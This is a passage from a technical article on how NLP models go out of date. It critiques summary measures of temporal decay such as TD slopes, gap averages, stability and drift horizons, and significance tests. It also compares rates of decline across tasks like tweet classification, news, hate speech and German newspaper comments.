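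The −0.7 is not a good estimate of how fast RoBERTa ages, because it rests on only six differences and three seeds. Agarwal and Nenkova did not treat the +3.5 as firm either. In their significance test on the ten differences, none of the deterioration scores for this task differed significantly from zero. The test also treats the four differences for the step from 2018 to 2019 as independent, although all four use the same two sets of tweets.

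Their broader conclusion is that models built on pretrained representations do not necessarily deteriorate, while retraining on newer data still helps. This is correct as a description of the matrix's rows, which follow one model across test periods, and its columns, which compare models on the same test period. But such models can still go stale, even when their scores rise. In the Amazon review task, the score of the RoBERTa model trained on 2001–2003 rose from 69.9 on the next three years to 73.9 on 2016–2018, but a model trained on 2013–2015 scored 78.9 on those same 2016–2018 reviews.

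### When the aligned score is a poor yardstick

The identity is true for any numbers, so checking that the terms add up can't detect an inaccurate aligned score. If M(j,j) is five points too low, the test period looks five points harder than it is and the old model looks five points less stale, but the two terms still sum to the total drop.

The most common reason for a low aligned score is too little training data from the test period. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks in which the training and test data come from different sources, illustrates the problem with images of wheat fields. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes it harder for a model to pick out. A model trained on European fields might therefore do worse on North American ones even if nothing were wrong with its training. The fair comparison is with a model trained on the test region, but that model needs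 as much training data as the original had, and none of the ten datasets in *WILDS* had enough.

Where possible, *WILDS* uses a compromise: it replaces some of the training data with an equal number of examples from the test region, then tests on that region's remaining examples. On the wheat pictures, the mixed model scored 63.3 and the original 49.6, so difficulty alone does not explain the original model's lower score. The temporal equivalent would be a model trained partly on period i and partly on period j. Because it has to fit both periods, it may score lower than a model trained only on period j, which would understate the loss from staleness.

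Equal numbers of documents don't guarantee equal amounts of training data either. The 2,000 tweets from 2019 contain 77% more marked names than the 2,000 from 2014. An aligned model for 2019 would have had many more examples to learn from, and cleaner ones.

Leakage instead raises the aligned score. Suppose near-copies of training examples add five points to every aligned score and nothing to the other cells. The estimated change in difficulty is still correct, because both aligned scores are too high by the same amount. But the old model appears five points staler than it is, and the measured drop in its score from its own period to the later one is five points too large.

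An aligned score also depends on the model. Luu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to predict which of two large AI conferences, AAAI or ICML, had published a paper. With ordinary GPT-2, the aligned score rose from 79.0 for 2009–2011 to 85.0 for 2018–2020, so the later papers seem easier. But when they first gave GPT-2 extra pretraining on scientific text from 2018–2020, the aligned score fell from 88.4 to 79.4 between the same periods, so the later papers seem harder. The model trained on the old labels scored 86.0 on the later papers, 6.6 points better than the aligned model. Whatever the cause, 79.4 was not the best score GPT-2 could reach on those papers.

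Iovine and colleagues call the aligned model an "oracle" and treat its accuracy as the highest any model could achieve. When an older model scores higher, they cap the ratio of the two accuracies at 1. The cap keeps their measures easy to read, but it also hides the cases that show the aligned model's accuracy is too low to serve as an upper limit.

Another option is to use the same reference model for every test period. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, continually trained language models on monthly web snapshots from May 2013 to July 2024 and tested them on text from each month. They then subtracted the score of one reference model trained from scratch on all the months. They didn't subtract the aligned score because a poor aligned model would make results on earlier and later months look better than they were. A fixed reference removes much of the difference in difficulty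 between months and gives every method the same baseline. But the reference model was trained on the whole period, so the gap between it and an older model doesn't measure only staleness.

Thomas and colleagues subtracted the aligned score, and their design suits this correction better than most because they gave each yearly model the same amount of training. The correction was necessary because the text in their web collections became more compressible over the years, and more predictable text could lower a model's prediction error even as the model went out of date. After the subtraction, error grew with the time gap between the training and test text in both directions, and grew faster when the test text was newer.

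Outsiders often have no aligned score to subtract for a commercial model, because they can't retrain it. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tested nine models on puzzles written by people and sorted the results by posting date. Every model did worse on puzzles posted after its knowledge cutoff than on those from 2020 or earlier. The drop ranged from 6 points for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (66.7% to 60.7%) to 24 for xAI's Grok 4.7 (56.5% to 32.0%). The models may have seen the older puzzles in training, which would be a form of leakage, or the recent puzzles may be harder in ways that hurt weaker models more. *Puzzling-Bench* does not settle which explanation is right. It had only 56 puzzles from after the cutoff, and only the three largest drops were more than twice their standard error.

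## How is a matrix reduced to a rate of decay or a useful life?

A ten-period matrix has 100 scores, too many to compare across tasks or use in a maintenance plan. So researchers reduce it to a single number, usually the points a model loses per year or the years until its score falls below some limit. The deterioration and adaptation scores in the last section are two such summaries. Four others are common, though all of them can be misleading.

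### Points lost per year

Luu and colleagues use a temporal degradation (TD) score, which estimates how many points a model loses for each year between its training text and its test text. They start from the staleness loss, so a hard test period does not count against an old model. For each test period j, they plot

D(i,j) = [M(j,j) − M(i,j)] × sign(i − j)

against the training period i, fit a straight line by least squares and take its slope. The last factor is +1 when the training text is newer than the test text and −1 when it is older. Without it, the losses on either side of the test period would form a V, and the fitted line could be flat however large the losses were. The TD score is the average slope over all test periods.

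The four scores for the politicians' tweets are enough for a rough estimate of the rate of decay. On the 2020 tweets, the model trained on 2015 tweets scored 29.6 points below the model trained on 2020 tweets, or 5.92 points for each year of the five-year gap. On the 2015 tweets, the 2020 model scored 45.6 points below the 2015 model, or 9.12 points a year. The average is 7.52 points a year. The published score, which also uses the years in between, is 7.72.

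Only the 5.92 comes from a forward cell, as in real use. The other slope measures how badly a new model handles old text, which matters to a historian but not to someone running a classifier. For news summarisation the two directions differ even more. The scores for the first and last periods give a loss of about 0.5 points a year forward and 1.4 backward, and the published TD score is 1.38. Because the best three summarisation systems on a leaderboard were within one point of each other, Luu and colleagues conclude from the 1.38 that being one period out of date matters more than the choice among those systems. The forward loss of about 0.5 points a year supports this conclusion much more weakly.

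A second problem is that fitting a straight line can rank models misleadingly. Suppose there are five yearly periods, and one model loses ten points whenever its training and test years differ, whether by one year or four. A second model loses 2.5 points for each year of difference, so it loses ten points only at four years. For the last test year, the fitted slope is 2.0 for the first model and 2.5 for the second. The second appears to age faster, although its loss is never larger and is usually smaller. For the middle test year the order reverses, because the first model's slope is 6.0 and the second's is still 2.5.

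Luu and colleagues measure how well a line fits by the correlation between D and the training date, which is 0.98 for the politicians' tweets and at least 0.74 for six of the other tasks, but only 0.30 for Yelp star ratings. *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models* (2023) repeats the calculation with three sizes of T5, a family of language models from Google. The line explained at least 95% of the variance for the politicians' tweets but only about half for news summarisation. Dividing every score by the average for its test year raised the figure for summarisation with the smallest model from 51% to 87%.

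Dividing by the average score also puts different tasks on one scale. With the smallest T5, the raw TD scores were 2.21 for summarisation and 0.08 for the politicians' tweets, a difference due mainly to summarisation being scored out of 100 and the tweet task out of 1. As a percentage of the average score, the decline was 7.0% a year for summarisation and 10.5% for the tweets, so performance fell faster on the tweets.

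The TD score also can't be negative, because in the full formula Luu and colleagues take the absolute value of each slope before averaging. A test year on which misaligned models happen to do better therefore counts as decay, and random scatter adds to the score instead of cancelling out. This may have happened with the Yelp reviews, where the scores for the first and last years imply a loss of about 0.03 points a year but the published TD score is 0.26.

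*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) applies the TD score to the year of a model's pretraining data, comparing only models with the same fine-tuning year and test year. *Is Your LLM Outdated?* (2024) also fits a line, but along a single row of the matrix, using one fixed model's prediction error on text from successive two-month periods. It calls the slope the Temporal Bias Index. Computing this index requires no retraining, but the slope includes any change in how hard the text is to predict, which the TD score removes.

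### Averages by temporal gap

A simpler approach avoids the straight line. Alkhalifa and colleagues group the cells by temporal gap and average each group:

P(G) = the mean of M(i,j) over all cells with j − i = G

Plotting P(G) against G gives a curve that can have any shape and keeps the forward and backward directions apart. The curve is least reliable at its ends, because few pairs of years have large gaps. Six years of data contain six pairs with a gap of zero, five with a gap of one year and only one with a gap of five. Alkhalifa and colleagues acknowledge that large gaps have fewer test sets. Their most striking result, from tweets about gender equality, is based on a single pair of years in each direction. BERT's score fell by more than 15% when it was trained on tweets from 2019 and tested on tweets from 2014, and by more than 10% when the years were swapped.

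The groups also contain different test years, so a change in difficulty can look like an effect of age. Agarwal and Nenkova's RoBERTa scores for finding names in tweets show how large this distortion can be. The table averages these scores by gap, except in the last row, which averages how far each model scored below the newest model tested on the same year.

| Temporal gap in years | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
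|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pairs of years** | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Average F1** | 71.7 | 71.9 | 71.8 | 73.1 | 77.8 |
| **Average points below the newest model** | 0 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

Comparing models within each test year shows that the loss in F1 grows with the gap between training and test years. Averaging F1 over all pairs with the same gap makes the model appear to improve with age, because the 2019 tweets are unusually easy and make up more of the pairs at longer gaps. They supply one of the five pairs at a gap of one year, half the pairs at four years and the only pair at five.

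Holzinger and Colletti average the forward cells in the same way and call the result a forgetting curve. They say it separates temporal distance from the difficulty of any single period. That is roughly true at short gaps, where many periods contribute, but not at long ones. On their 104 periods of yearbook portraits, every model's curve ends near 50%, the accuracy of guessing. Only the first four training cutoffs can contribute to a gap of 100 periods, and the models from the earliest cutoffs had hardly any portraits to learn from. Those trained only on 1905 averaged between 45% and 51% on later years. The curves may therefore end near 50% because these models never learned the task, rather than because their knowledge went out of date.

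### The diagonal average minus the forward average

Holzinger and Colletti's main summary is a single "decay" figure:

decay = the mean of M(i,i) over all periods − the mean of M(i,j) over all cells with j > i

For prediction error, where lower is better, they reverse the subtraction, because a positive result is supposed to mean that models do worse on future data than on data from their own period.

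The diagonal average minus the forward average can also be positive when older models do just as well as newer ones. For example, suppose four successive periods have aligned scores of 90, 88, 86 and 84, and every older model matches the aligned model in each period. The diagonal average is 87. The forward cells contain one score of 88, two of 86 and three of 84, because later periods have more earlier models to test. Their average is 85.33, which gives an apparent decay of 1.67 points. If the scores instead rose from 84 to 90 because the periods became easier, there would be an apparent gain of 1.67 points.

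Li and colleagues subtract a fixed reference score from every cell in a column before averaging, which would correct for this. In the example, if a reference model also scored 90, 88, 86 and 84, every cell would become zero, and so would the decay.

A single figure for the whole matrix also combines rows that may behave in opposite ways. Holzinger and Colletti report both an overall decay and the decay at several training cutoffs. Convolutional networks, image models that build up features from small patches of a picture, had overall decays of 12 to 14 points. Those trained up to 1944 averaged 97% on portraits from 1944 and 80% on later ones, a decay of 16.7 points. Those trained up to 1978 averaged 82% on portraits from 1978 and 87% on later ones, a decay of −5.3 points. The overall figure is closer to the 1944 result partly because early cutoffs have more future years to test on and so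 contribute more cells. In a full matrix of 104 periods, the first ten rows supply 985 of the 5,356 forward cells and the last ten supply 45.

Decay is also a poor way to choose a model, because a model that has learned nothing won't decay. The yearbook model with the least decay, a small network with no built-in assumptions about image structure, lost 7.1 points and averaged 62.3% on future years. The largest convolutional network lost 13.7 points but still averaged 79.0%. Holzinger and Colletti report the future average next to the decay, so readers can see when a model with low decay is also inaccurate.

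### Ratios and horizons

Iovine and colleagues propose measures that are closer to a useful life. All but one rest on the share of the aligned score that an older model keeps:

g(i,j) = M(i,j) / M(j,j), capped at 1

From this they define a stability horizon, the largest number of periods h for which g(i,i+h) is at least some threshold δ. With δ = 0.9, for example, the horizon is how long the model keeps 90% of the aligned score. Their adaptation score, which is different from Agarwal and Nenkova's, averages over the next n periods before dividing:

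adaptation score = the mean of M(i,i+k) / the mean of M(i+k,i+k), for k = 1 to n

They tried these measures on the task of identifying land use, such as an airport or a hospital, from satellite images. They set δ at 0.6 and tested each year's model up to six years ahead. For a model that simply continued training on each new year's images, the stability horizons from ten starting years were 4, 6, 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 6, 6 and 6, an average of 5.1 years. Four of the ten reached the six-year limit, so those models may have lasted longer and the true average may be higher.

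The threshold of 0.6 is lenient, especially when guessing scores well. On the politicians' tweets, the 2015 model kept 48.4/78.0 = 0.62 of the aligned score in 2020. It would pass, with a stability horizon of at least five years, even though it scored no better than a coin flip. With two equally common classes, guessing is 50% accurate, so the ratio will hardly ever fall below 0.5. One remedy is to subtract the guessing score from both numbers before dividing. Using the 48.6 calculated earlier for a coin flip, the ratio becomes (48.4 − 48.6)/(78.0 − 48.6), or about zero. The satellite task has many categories, so guessing is much less successful and 0.6 is a more reasonable limit.

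The formula also gives the last period in which a model passes, even if it failed earlier. At δ = 0.6, a model with ratios of 0.90, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.70 over four years has a stability horizon of four years, although it was below the limit in the second and third years. Iovine and colleagues describe the measure as how long a model remains reliable before it drops below an acceptable level, which would be one year here. For planning maintenance, it is better to count only the periods before the first failure.

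Each method in the comparison is measured against its own aligned scores, so a method with weak aligned scores can look better than it is. Synaptic intelligence, which discourages changes to the parts of a model that mattered most for earlier data, had the highest adaptation score on the satellite images (80.1%, against 75.9% for continued training). But continued training was slightly more accurate on future years, at 27.1% against 26.8%. Its baseline was higher, because its accuracy on its own years was 32.5%, against 30.8% for synaptic intelligence.

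The remaining measure, the drift horizon, is meant to find when a change in the score becomes statistically evident. It keeps a running total that starts at zero:

S(h) = max(0, S(h−1) + |M(i,i+h) − M(i,i)| − ε)

Here ε is an allowance for noise, and the drift horizon is the first h at which S(h) exceeds a limit λ. If a model's score stays five points away from its original value and ε is two points, S(h) grows by three points a year and exceeds a limit of 15 in the sixth year.

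The formula uses raw scores and ignores the direction of change, so a harder or easier test period raises the total even if the model is no staler than before. The ten-point jump on the 2019 tweets would add as much as a ten-point fall. The researcher picks λ, and it doesn't depend on the size of the test set or the variation between seeds, so crossing it is not a significance test in the usual sense.

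In the satellite example, the drift horizons were 2, 7, 7, 7, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7 and 7, with an average of 6.4 years. But 7 is a code for a total that never passed the limit within six years. With 10 as the code, the average would have been 8.8. Iovine and colleagues note that most methods they tested had drift horizons of about six years, and suggest a common limit beyond which adaptation becomes ineffective. The length of the test window is a simpler explanation. One method averaged 16.2% on its own years and only 6.9% on later ones, yet its drift horizon was 6.3 years. Synaptic intelligence fell less, from 30.8% to 26.8%, but had a shorter drift horizon of 6.0 years.

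When some models outlast the window, it is better to report how many did so and give the median. For the stability horizons above, that would be "four of ten lasted at least six years, with a median of five".

### How certain are these numbers?

A matrix of six periods has 36 scores but only six models (or six sets of seeds) and six test sets. A poor training run lowers every score in that model's row, and an easy test set raises every score in its column. The scores are therefore not independent, and standard significance tests, which assume that they are, can make a result look more certain than it is.

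Luu and colleagues use a Wald test, which divides the fitted slope by its standard error and checks whether the result is too far from zero to be chance. All their tasks except Yelp passed at the 5% level. The shared aligned score is a particular problem for this test. Suppose nothing changes over five years, but the aligned score for the middle year is two points too high by luck. The other four models, older and newer, then all seem to have lost two points, and after the change of sign the fitted slope is 1.2 points a year. Such errors would tend to cancel across test years if Luu and colleagues averaged the signed slopes, but they average absolute values, which can't cancel. Chance is still a poor explanation for a slope of nearly eight points a year with a correlation of 0.98, but it is a serious possibility for slopes below one point.

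Agarwal and Nenkova use a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which doesn't require the differences to be normally distributed. The test ranks the differences by size, ignoring sign, then compares the rank total of the positive differences with that of the negative ones. RoBERTa's ten anchored deterioration differences on the name-finding task have rank totals of 42 and 13, which gives a p-value of about 0.16. The four largest differences account for 34 of the 42 and all involve the 2019 tweets, so they are not independent.

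This test uses scores averaged over seeds, so it leaves out the variation between training runs. As a partial check, Agarwal and Nenkova recalculated their significant scores for each of the three runs and found the signs stayed the same.

*Time Matters* (2024), a study of biomedical language models, does the opposite. For each pair of periods, it runs a t-test comparing five runs of the misaligned model with five runs of the aligned one. This shows whether the gap between two cells is larger than the variation between runs. Even with more runs, it can't show whether the same gap would appear with another pair of years. A six-period matrix also has 30 such comparisons, so at the 5% level one or two would be significant on average even if dates made no difference.

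Holzinger and Colletti ran no formal tests and advise readers to rely on differences between families of models rather than the exact ranking. Even a few repeated runs may be too many for models that are expensive to train. Li and colleagues estimated the variation between runs from three runs of one training method and used that estimate to judge the other methods.

Resampling whole periods better accounts for the shared models and test sets. In the simplest version, a researcher removes one period at a time and recalculates the summary. Removing the 2019 tests changes RoBERTa's anchored deterioration score from +3.2 to −0.5, while removing any other test year, from 2015 to 2018, leaves it between +2.7 and +4.9. The anchored adaptation score of +1.4 stays between +1.2 and +1.6 whichever test year is removed.

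A bootstrap draws periods at random, with repeats allowed, until it has as many as the original matrix. It then recalculates the summary from those periods' rows and columns, keeping their real dates so that the temporal gaps stay correct. The spread of the results over about a thousand repetitions gives a rough margin of error. With only five or six periods, the margin is very rough, and it will usually be too narrow if neighbouring years resemble each other.

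### Which summary for which decision?

The fitted slope is a convenient way to rank tasks by how quickly their labels go out of date, provided that it uses only forward cells and comes with a measure of how well the line fits. If the tasks have different metrics, the slope should be expressed as a percentage of the average score.

A team that wants to know how far behind its model will be in three years needs the average staleness loss at a three-year gap and the number of pairs averaged. This average does not predict the model's score, which also depends on how hard the text will be by then.

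The average forward score over the same cells is better than any measure of decay for choosing between two models. Both models are tested on the same periods, so difficulty affects the comparison much less, and a model gains no advantage from starting with a low score.

If a service must keep its accuracy above a fixed level, the model's useful life ends when its raw score first drops below that level, whatever the cause. A ratio to the aligned score is the wrong measure of this limit, because it can stay close to 1 while both models become unacceptable. The ratio is the right measure for checking whether retraining would solve the problem. Even a reliable estimate of useful life isn't enough to set a retraining date, because the best schedule also depends on the costs of retraining and of mistakes, as *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) points out.

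## How quickly do models become unreliable, and on which tasks?

How fast a model goes out of date depends heavily on the task. Luu and colleagues ran more than 500 experiments on eight tasks, mainly with GPT-2. On one task, a model lost almost six points of F1 for each year that its labels aged, while on another it lost nothing in six years. The scores themselves are dated, but the differences between tasks are still useful because they depend largely on the text and the labels.

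### Eight tasks with one model

The published TD scores average the forward and backward losses. They range from 0.26 points a year for predicting restaurant ratings to 5.46 for predicting a news article's publisher and 7.72 for predicting a politician's party. The table below shows the two directions separately, as the staleness loss between each task's first and last periods divided by the years between their midpoints. The last column gives the forward loss as a percentage of the aligned score.

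| Task | Periods compared | Points lost per year, forward | Points lost per year, backward | Forward loss per year, % of aligned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher of a news article | 2009–10 and 2015–16 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 6.8 |
| Party of a politician's tweet | 2015 and 2020 | 5.9 | 9.1 | 7.6 |
| Conference of an AI paper | 2009–11 and 2018–20 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Framing of a news article | 2009–10 and 2015–16 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 3.7 |
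| Type of a name in a tweet | 2014 and 2019 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Type of a scientific term | 1980–99 and 2010–16 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| News summarisation | 2009–10 and 2015–16 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Star rating of a Yelp review | 2013 and 2019 | 0.0 | under 0.1 | 0.0 |

Two of these tasks use tweets, but their TD scores differ eightfold (7.72 for predicting a politician's party, 0.96 for identifying the type of a name). Their forward losses alone differ about fivefold. This is likely because a politician's party shows mainly in what the party is talking about that year, while the words around a name, which usually show whether it belongs to a person or a place, change little.

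The same contrast appears in two tasks that use one collection of news articles, summarising an article and identifying its publisher. Relative to the aligned score, performance fell more than four times as fast on the publisher task as on summarisation. Everything needed for a summary is in the article, but to identify the publisher a model needs to know what each newspaper tends to cover and its writing style.

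Luu and colleagues count framing among their three most robust tasks because its TD score is only 0.98 points, but its decline is the third fastest of the eight tasks as a share of the achievable score. Even an up-to-date model scored only 33.4 on the later articles, so the old model was losing 3.7% of the achievable score each year. On scientific terms, a small yearly loss adds up to 15 points because the two periods are more than 20 years apart.

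Two later papers repeated some of this work with other models. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* reports results that agree with the original ones. *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models* gives enough detail to compare rates for a three-billion-parameter T5. On politicians' tweets from 2016 to 2019, models trained and tested on the same year averaged an F1 of 83.4, and the model trained on 2015 averaged 68.9. Over an average gap of two and a half years, that is a loss of 5.8 points a year, almost the same as for GPT-2. On summarisation, T5 lost about 1.9 points a year, roughly four times GPT-2's rate. The two studies used the same collection of articles but different years and period lengths, so the rate for a single task may depend on how researchers divide the data.

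### Tasks on which old models hold up

Alkhalifa and colleagues followed three collections for longer:

- tweets about gender equality from 2014 to 2019, labelled as supporting or opposing it according to their hashtags
- tweets on any subject from 2013 to 2020, labelled as positive or negative according to their emojis
- Amazon book reviews from 2000 to 2018, with either one star or five

Performance fell most steeply on the gender-equality tweets, whether the test text was older or newer than the training text. Most models also did slightly worse in both directions on the general tweets. On book reviews, they did worse on older text but held steady on newer text, and at gaps of 11 years or more they often did better than on reviews from their training year.

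Alkhalifa and colleagues attribute the difference to vocabulary. The number of distinct words used each year grew in both collections of tweets, where about 60% of the words in a year's vocabulary appeared in no other year. In the book reviews the vocabulary shrank, so the early reviews used to train a model already contained most of the words in later ones.

These results show that the book-review models did not deteriorate, but the models may still have become outdated. The averages by temporal gap use raw scores, and reviews with a smaller vocabulary may be easier to classify. The averages could therefore hide a loss like the one in Agarwal and Nenkova's Amazon matrix, where the oldest model's score rose but still fell behind a newer model's.

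### New names and new topics

Ushio and Camacho-Collados (2024), in *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models*, tested ten pretrained models on five Twitter tasks. They trained each model once only on older tweets and once on an equally large mixture of older tweets and tweets from the test period. The loss in the table is how much better the models did on average when trained on the mixture, measured in F1 points for finding names and classifying topics and in accuracy points for the other tasks. The last column gives the approximate share of the mixture that came from the test period, calculated from the dataset sizes.

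| Task | Older training tweets | Test tweets | Average loss | New tweets in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting hate speech | Sept 2013 – March 2015 | 4–14 March 2015 | 4.5 | 32% |
| Finding names | Sept 2019 – Aug 2020 | Sept 2020 – Aug 2021 | 2.4 | 31% |
| Checking what a name refers to | Feb 2020 – Aug 2021 | Aug – Nov 2021 | 1.7 | 46% |
| Classifying topics | Sept 2019 – Aug 2020 | Sept 2020 – Aug 2021 | 0.8 | 22% |
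| Classifying sentiment | Feb 2014 – Dec 2016 | 2018 | −0.1 | 17% |

Performance dropped consistently across models on the first three tasks, but not on topic and sentiment. Ushio and Camacho-Collados attribute the difference to how much each task depends on names and events. A reader can usually tell whether a tweet is happy or angry without knowing who it is about, but checking what a name refers to requires knowing of the person or thing.

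The individual errors support this explanation. Ushio and Camacho-Collados looked for test tweets that every model got wrong when trained on old data and right when trained on the mixture, in all 30 runs. They found 44 in the task of checking what a name refers to and 15 in hate speech detection. Their printed examples from the first task name characters in a Japanese and an Indian television series that aired in 2021, during the test period. The hate speech examples are insults aimed at contestants on the cooking show *My Kitchen Rules*. A model trained before those episodes would have had little chance to learn which contestants people were attacking.

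The length of the gap between training and test data does not explain how the tasks rank. The hate-speech test began the day after the training data ended and covered only 11 days, yet it showed the largest loss. The sentiment test showed no loss, even though it came more than a year after its training data.

Two features of the design make the ranking less certain. Topic and sentiment had the smallest shares of new tweets in their mixtures, so they had the least chance to show a benefit from new data. Leakage may also have affected the hate-speech result, because the mixture contained other tweets from the same 11 days, some of which may have come from the same authors or discussed the same episode.

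### Changes in how common each label is

Label shift, a change in the proportions of the labels, can make a model unreliable even if the language doesn't change. Luu and colleagues found notable label shift in three of their eight tasks (conference, framing and party). In the party task, the ratio of Republican to Democratic tweets reversed between 2015 and 2020.

A rough calculation suggests that this reversal explains only a small part of the 29.6 points by which the 2015 model trailed the 2020 model. Suppose the strength of a tweet's evidence for one party over the other follows a bell curve for each party, with both curves equally wide and far enough apart for an up-to-date model to score 78 on the 2020 tweets. A model fitted equally well to the language of 2020 but to the party mix of 2015 would score between 72 and 73. The reversal would explain five or six points, and changes in what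 the parties wrote about, how they wrote and who was tweeting would explain the other 24 or so.

The publisher task shows that a model can become outdated quickly even without label shift. Luu and colleagues sampled equal numbers of articles from Fox News, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* in every period, and the old model still fell 35.8 points behind.

Ushio and Camacho-Collados tested the effect of label proportions directly. In their hate-speech data, the mixture contained a larger share of hateful tweets than the older training set. When they gave both sets the same share, the average relative improvement from using newer tweets fell from 5.2% to 3.1%. That suggests label proportions caused about two-fifths of the loss. The estimate is uncertain because they equalised the shares by discarding training tweets, which could have hurt the mixture, and because the results for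 individual models ranged from an improvement of 5.5% to a decline of about 1%.

### Slow drift and sudden events

Over whole years, a model's performance often declines at a fairly steady rate, as the straight-line fits for most of Luu and colleagues' tasks suggest. A yearly rate can be less accurate over shorter periods, when a single event can matter more than months of gradual change.

Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, studied reader comments submitted to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. The newspaper's moderators had rejected about 6.5% of them as abusive or otherwise unpublishable. After balancing the two classes, Justen and colleagues divided the comments into five four-month blocks and cut each block to 5,007 comments. They then trained a classifier on each block and tested it on all five. The classifiers were conventional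 and used the 3,000 most frequent words and word pairs.

F1 fell by up to 31 points when classifiers were tested on comments newer than their training data, and by little or nothing when they were tested on older ones. Scores were notably low on the last block, March to June 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic reached Germany. The word "corona" appeared 123 times in the comments from January and February and 3,019 times in those from March and April. Justen and colleagues suggest that losses on older comments were small because news builds on older stories, so a classifier trained on later comments has also seen the earlier vocabulary.

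A second experiment shows the pandemic's effect month by month. Justen and colleagues trained one classifier on comments from before November 2019 and another on the same number of comments from the whole period, about a third of them from the test months. They compared the two on the same test comments.

| F1 (out of 100) | Nov | Dec | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
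| **Trained on older comments only** | 65.5 | 62.1 | 64.1 | 59.3 | 52.5 | 53.2 | 53.7 | 47.3 |
| **Trained on the whole period** | 69.3 | 67.2 | 65.1 | 63.6 | 64.2 | 61.7 | 62.4 | 57.2 |
| **Difference** | 3.8 | 5.1 | 1.0 | 4.3 | 11.7 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 9.9 |

Until February, the older classifier trailed the newer one by one to five points. In March the gap jumped to nearly 12 points and stayed above eight through June. A straight line fitted to these eight months would hide the jump, and its slope would not match the trend before or after it.

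The older classifier lost 18 points between November and June, but the newer one lost 12, so much of the older classifier's loss may be because the June comments were harder to classify. Most of the newer classifier's training data was also old, so staleness could still explain some of its 12-point loss.

Other events can change language as quickly as pandemics do. Pramanick, Beck and colleagues note in *The challenges of temporal alignment on Twitter during crises* that the meaning and frequency of words on Twitter can change within days during a crisis.

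A model's performance can drop and then partly recover as the test period moves further from the training period. *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models* tests 58 small T5 models, each trained on one month of news from 2012 to 2016, on all 58 months, which gives a matrix of 3,364 cells. Each model predicted text best in its own month, but it also did relatively well on the same month in other years. A model trained on news from one December may therefore do better on the following December than on the June in between.

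### Moderation and misinformation studies from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies also find that performance depends on the test period, but they do little to confirm particular rates of decline. *Hatevolution* (2025) tested fixed language models on hate speech from each year between 2017 and 2022. Scores varied sharply from year to year. Over the period, most models' F1 scores fell for hateful text and rose for non-hateful text. The models may have been missing new forms of abuse. A decline in the share of hateful examples could produce the same pattern, because F1 for a class tends to fall as the class becomes rarer, even if the model recognises it equally well.

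*ParsHate* (2026) covers Persian tweets from 2013 to 2022. A Llama 3 model trained on 80% of the data from all years reached a macro F1 of 79.0. The same kind of model scored 74.8 when its training tweets came from an older dataset covering 2020 to early 2023. The 4.2-point gap reflects both the dates and any differences in how the two teams collected and labelled their tweets. Models trained and tested within a single year had less training data and did worst, at 63.5 to 67.7, so here a lack of data lowered scores more than a mismatch of dates did.

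*Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) repeats a 2023 experiment by Stepanova and Ross on misinformation classification. Moving from the dataset's original split to a chronological one lowered macro F1 from 88.1 to 82.0 with two classes and from 73.7 to 67.3 with six. Micro F1, which gives every example equal weight, fell by only 3.3 and 1.9 points, because performance dropped most on the rarer classes. A site that monitored only overall accuracy could therefore miss much of the decline.

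None of these comparisons varies the training year and the test year independently, so their differences cannot show how much performance a model loses for each year between training and testing.

### Can vocabulary predict the loss?

If changes in vocabulary make a model less accurate, a developer might be able to estimate the drop in accuracy by comparing old and new text, without paying for new labels. Luu and colleagues took the 10,000 most frequent words from each period and measured how many each pair of periods shared. The correlation between this overlap and the models' scores was 0.84 for party, 0.80 for framing, 0.79 for conference, 0.72 for both scientific terms and summarisation, 0.65 for publisher, 0.51 for the type of a name and 0.14 for restaurant ratings.

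Alkhalifa and colleagues compared four measures on their own data and preferred the familiarity score:

familiarity = number of test words that also occur in the training text / number of test words that do not

If the test text has 10,000 distinct words and 8,000 of them occur in the training text, the familiarity is 8,000/2,000 = 4. Familiarity's correlation with performance was 0.54 for gender equality, 0.49 for the general tweets and 0.58 for book reviews. The Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words in the two texts combined, correlated more strongly with performance on gender equality (0.73) and book reviews (0.66) but less strongly on the general tweets (0.29). Alkhalifa and colleagues chose familiarity because it was the most consistent, but it accounts for only 24% to 33% of the variation in scores.

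These correlations may also overstate how much vocabulary explains. Shared vocabulary and scores both tend to decline as the gap between training and test periods grows, so they would be correlated even if new words did no harm. Neither study checks whether vocabulary predicts the loss better than the number of years does.

Measures such as the Jaccard index are also limited because they give the same value in both directions. Justen and colleagues used a similarly symmetric comparison of ranked word lists on the German comments, and the pandemic block differed from all the others. That matched the large forward losses, but it would have predicted equally large backward losses, which did not occur. Familiarity can differ by direction, which may be why it fits the book reviews, where early models handled later text well but later models struggled with earlier text.

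A measure based on words alone cannot take account of the labels. The publisher and summarisation tasks use the same collection of articles, so their vocabularies probably changed in similar ways, but their models' performance declined at very different rates. A sudden fall in familiarity is an easily obtained sign that the text has changed and that someone should label a sample, but it does not measure how many points the model has lost.

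### Why a rate for one task does not apply to another

Even within one task, hate speech and abuse detection, reported rates of decline vary widely. The Twitter models lost 4.5 points on tweets from a period that began a day after their training data ended. The older German classifier was at most about five points behind for four months, then nearly 12 behind in the fifth. Justen and colleagues also cite an Italian study by Florio and colleagues, in which two classifiers lost 23 and 28 points over six months of test tweets. At a constant rate, the first classifier would lose 45 points a year, and if it started with an F1 of 80, it would reach zero in under two years. The figures are even harder to compare because some include changes in difficulty and others don't.

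The studies differ in language, platform and model, and in how researchers found the text. A dataset built around a television show becomes dated as the show does. The topics of the newspaper's comments changed with the news, and its own moderators decided which comments to reject and could change their standards at any time.

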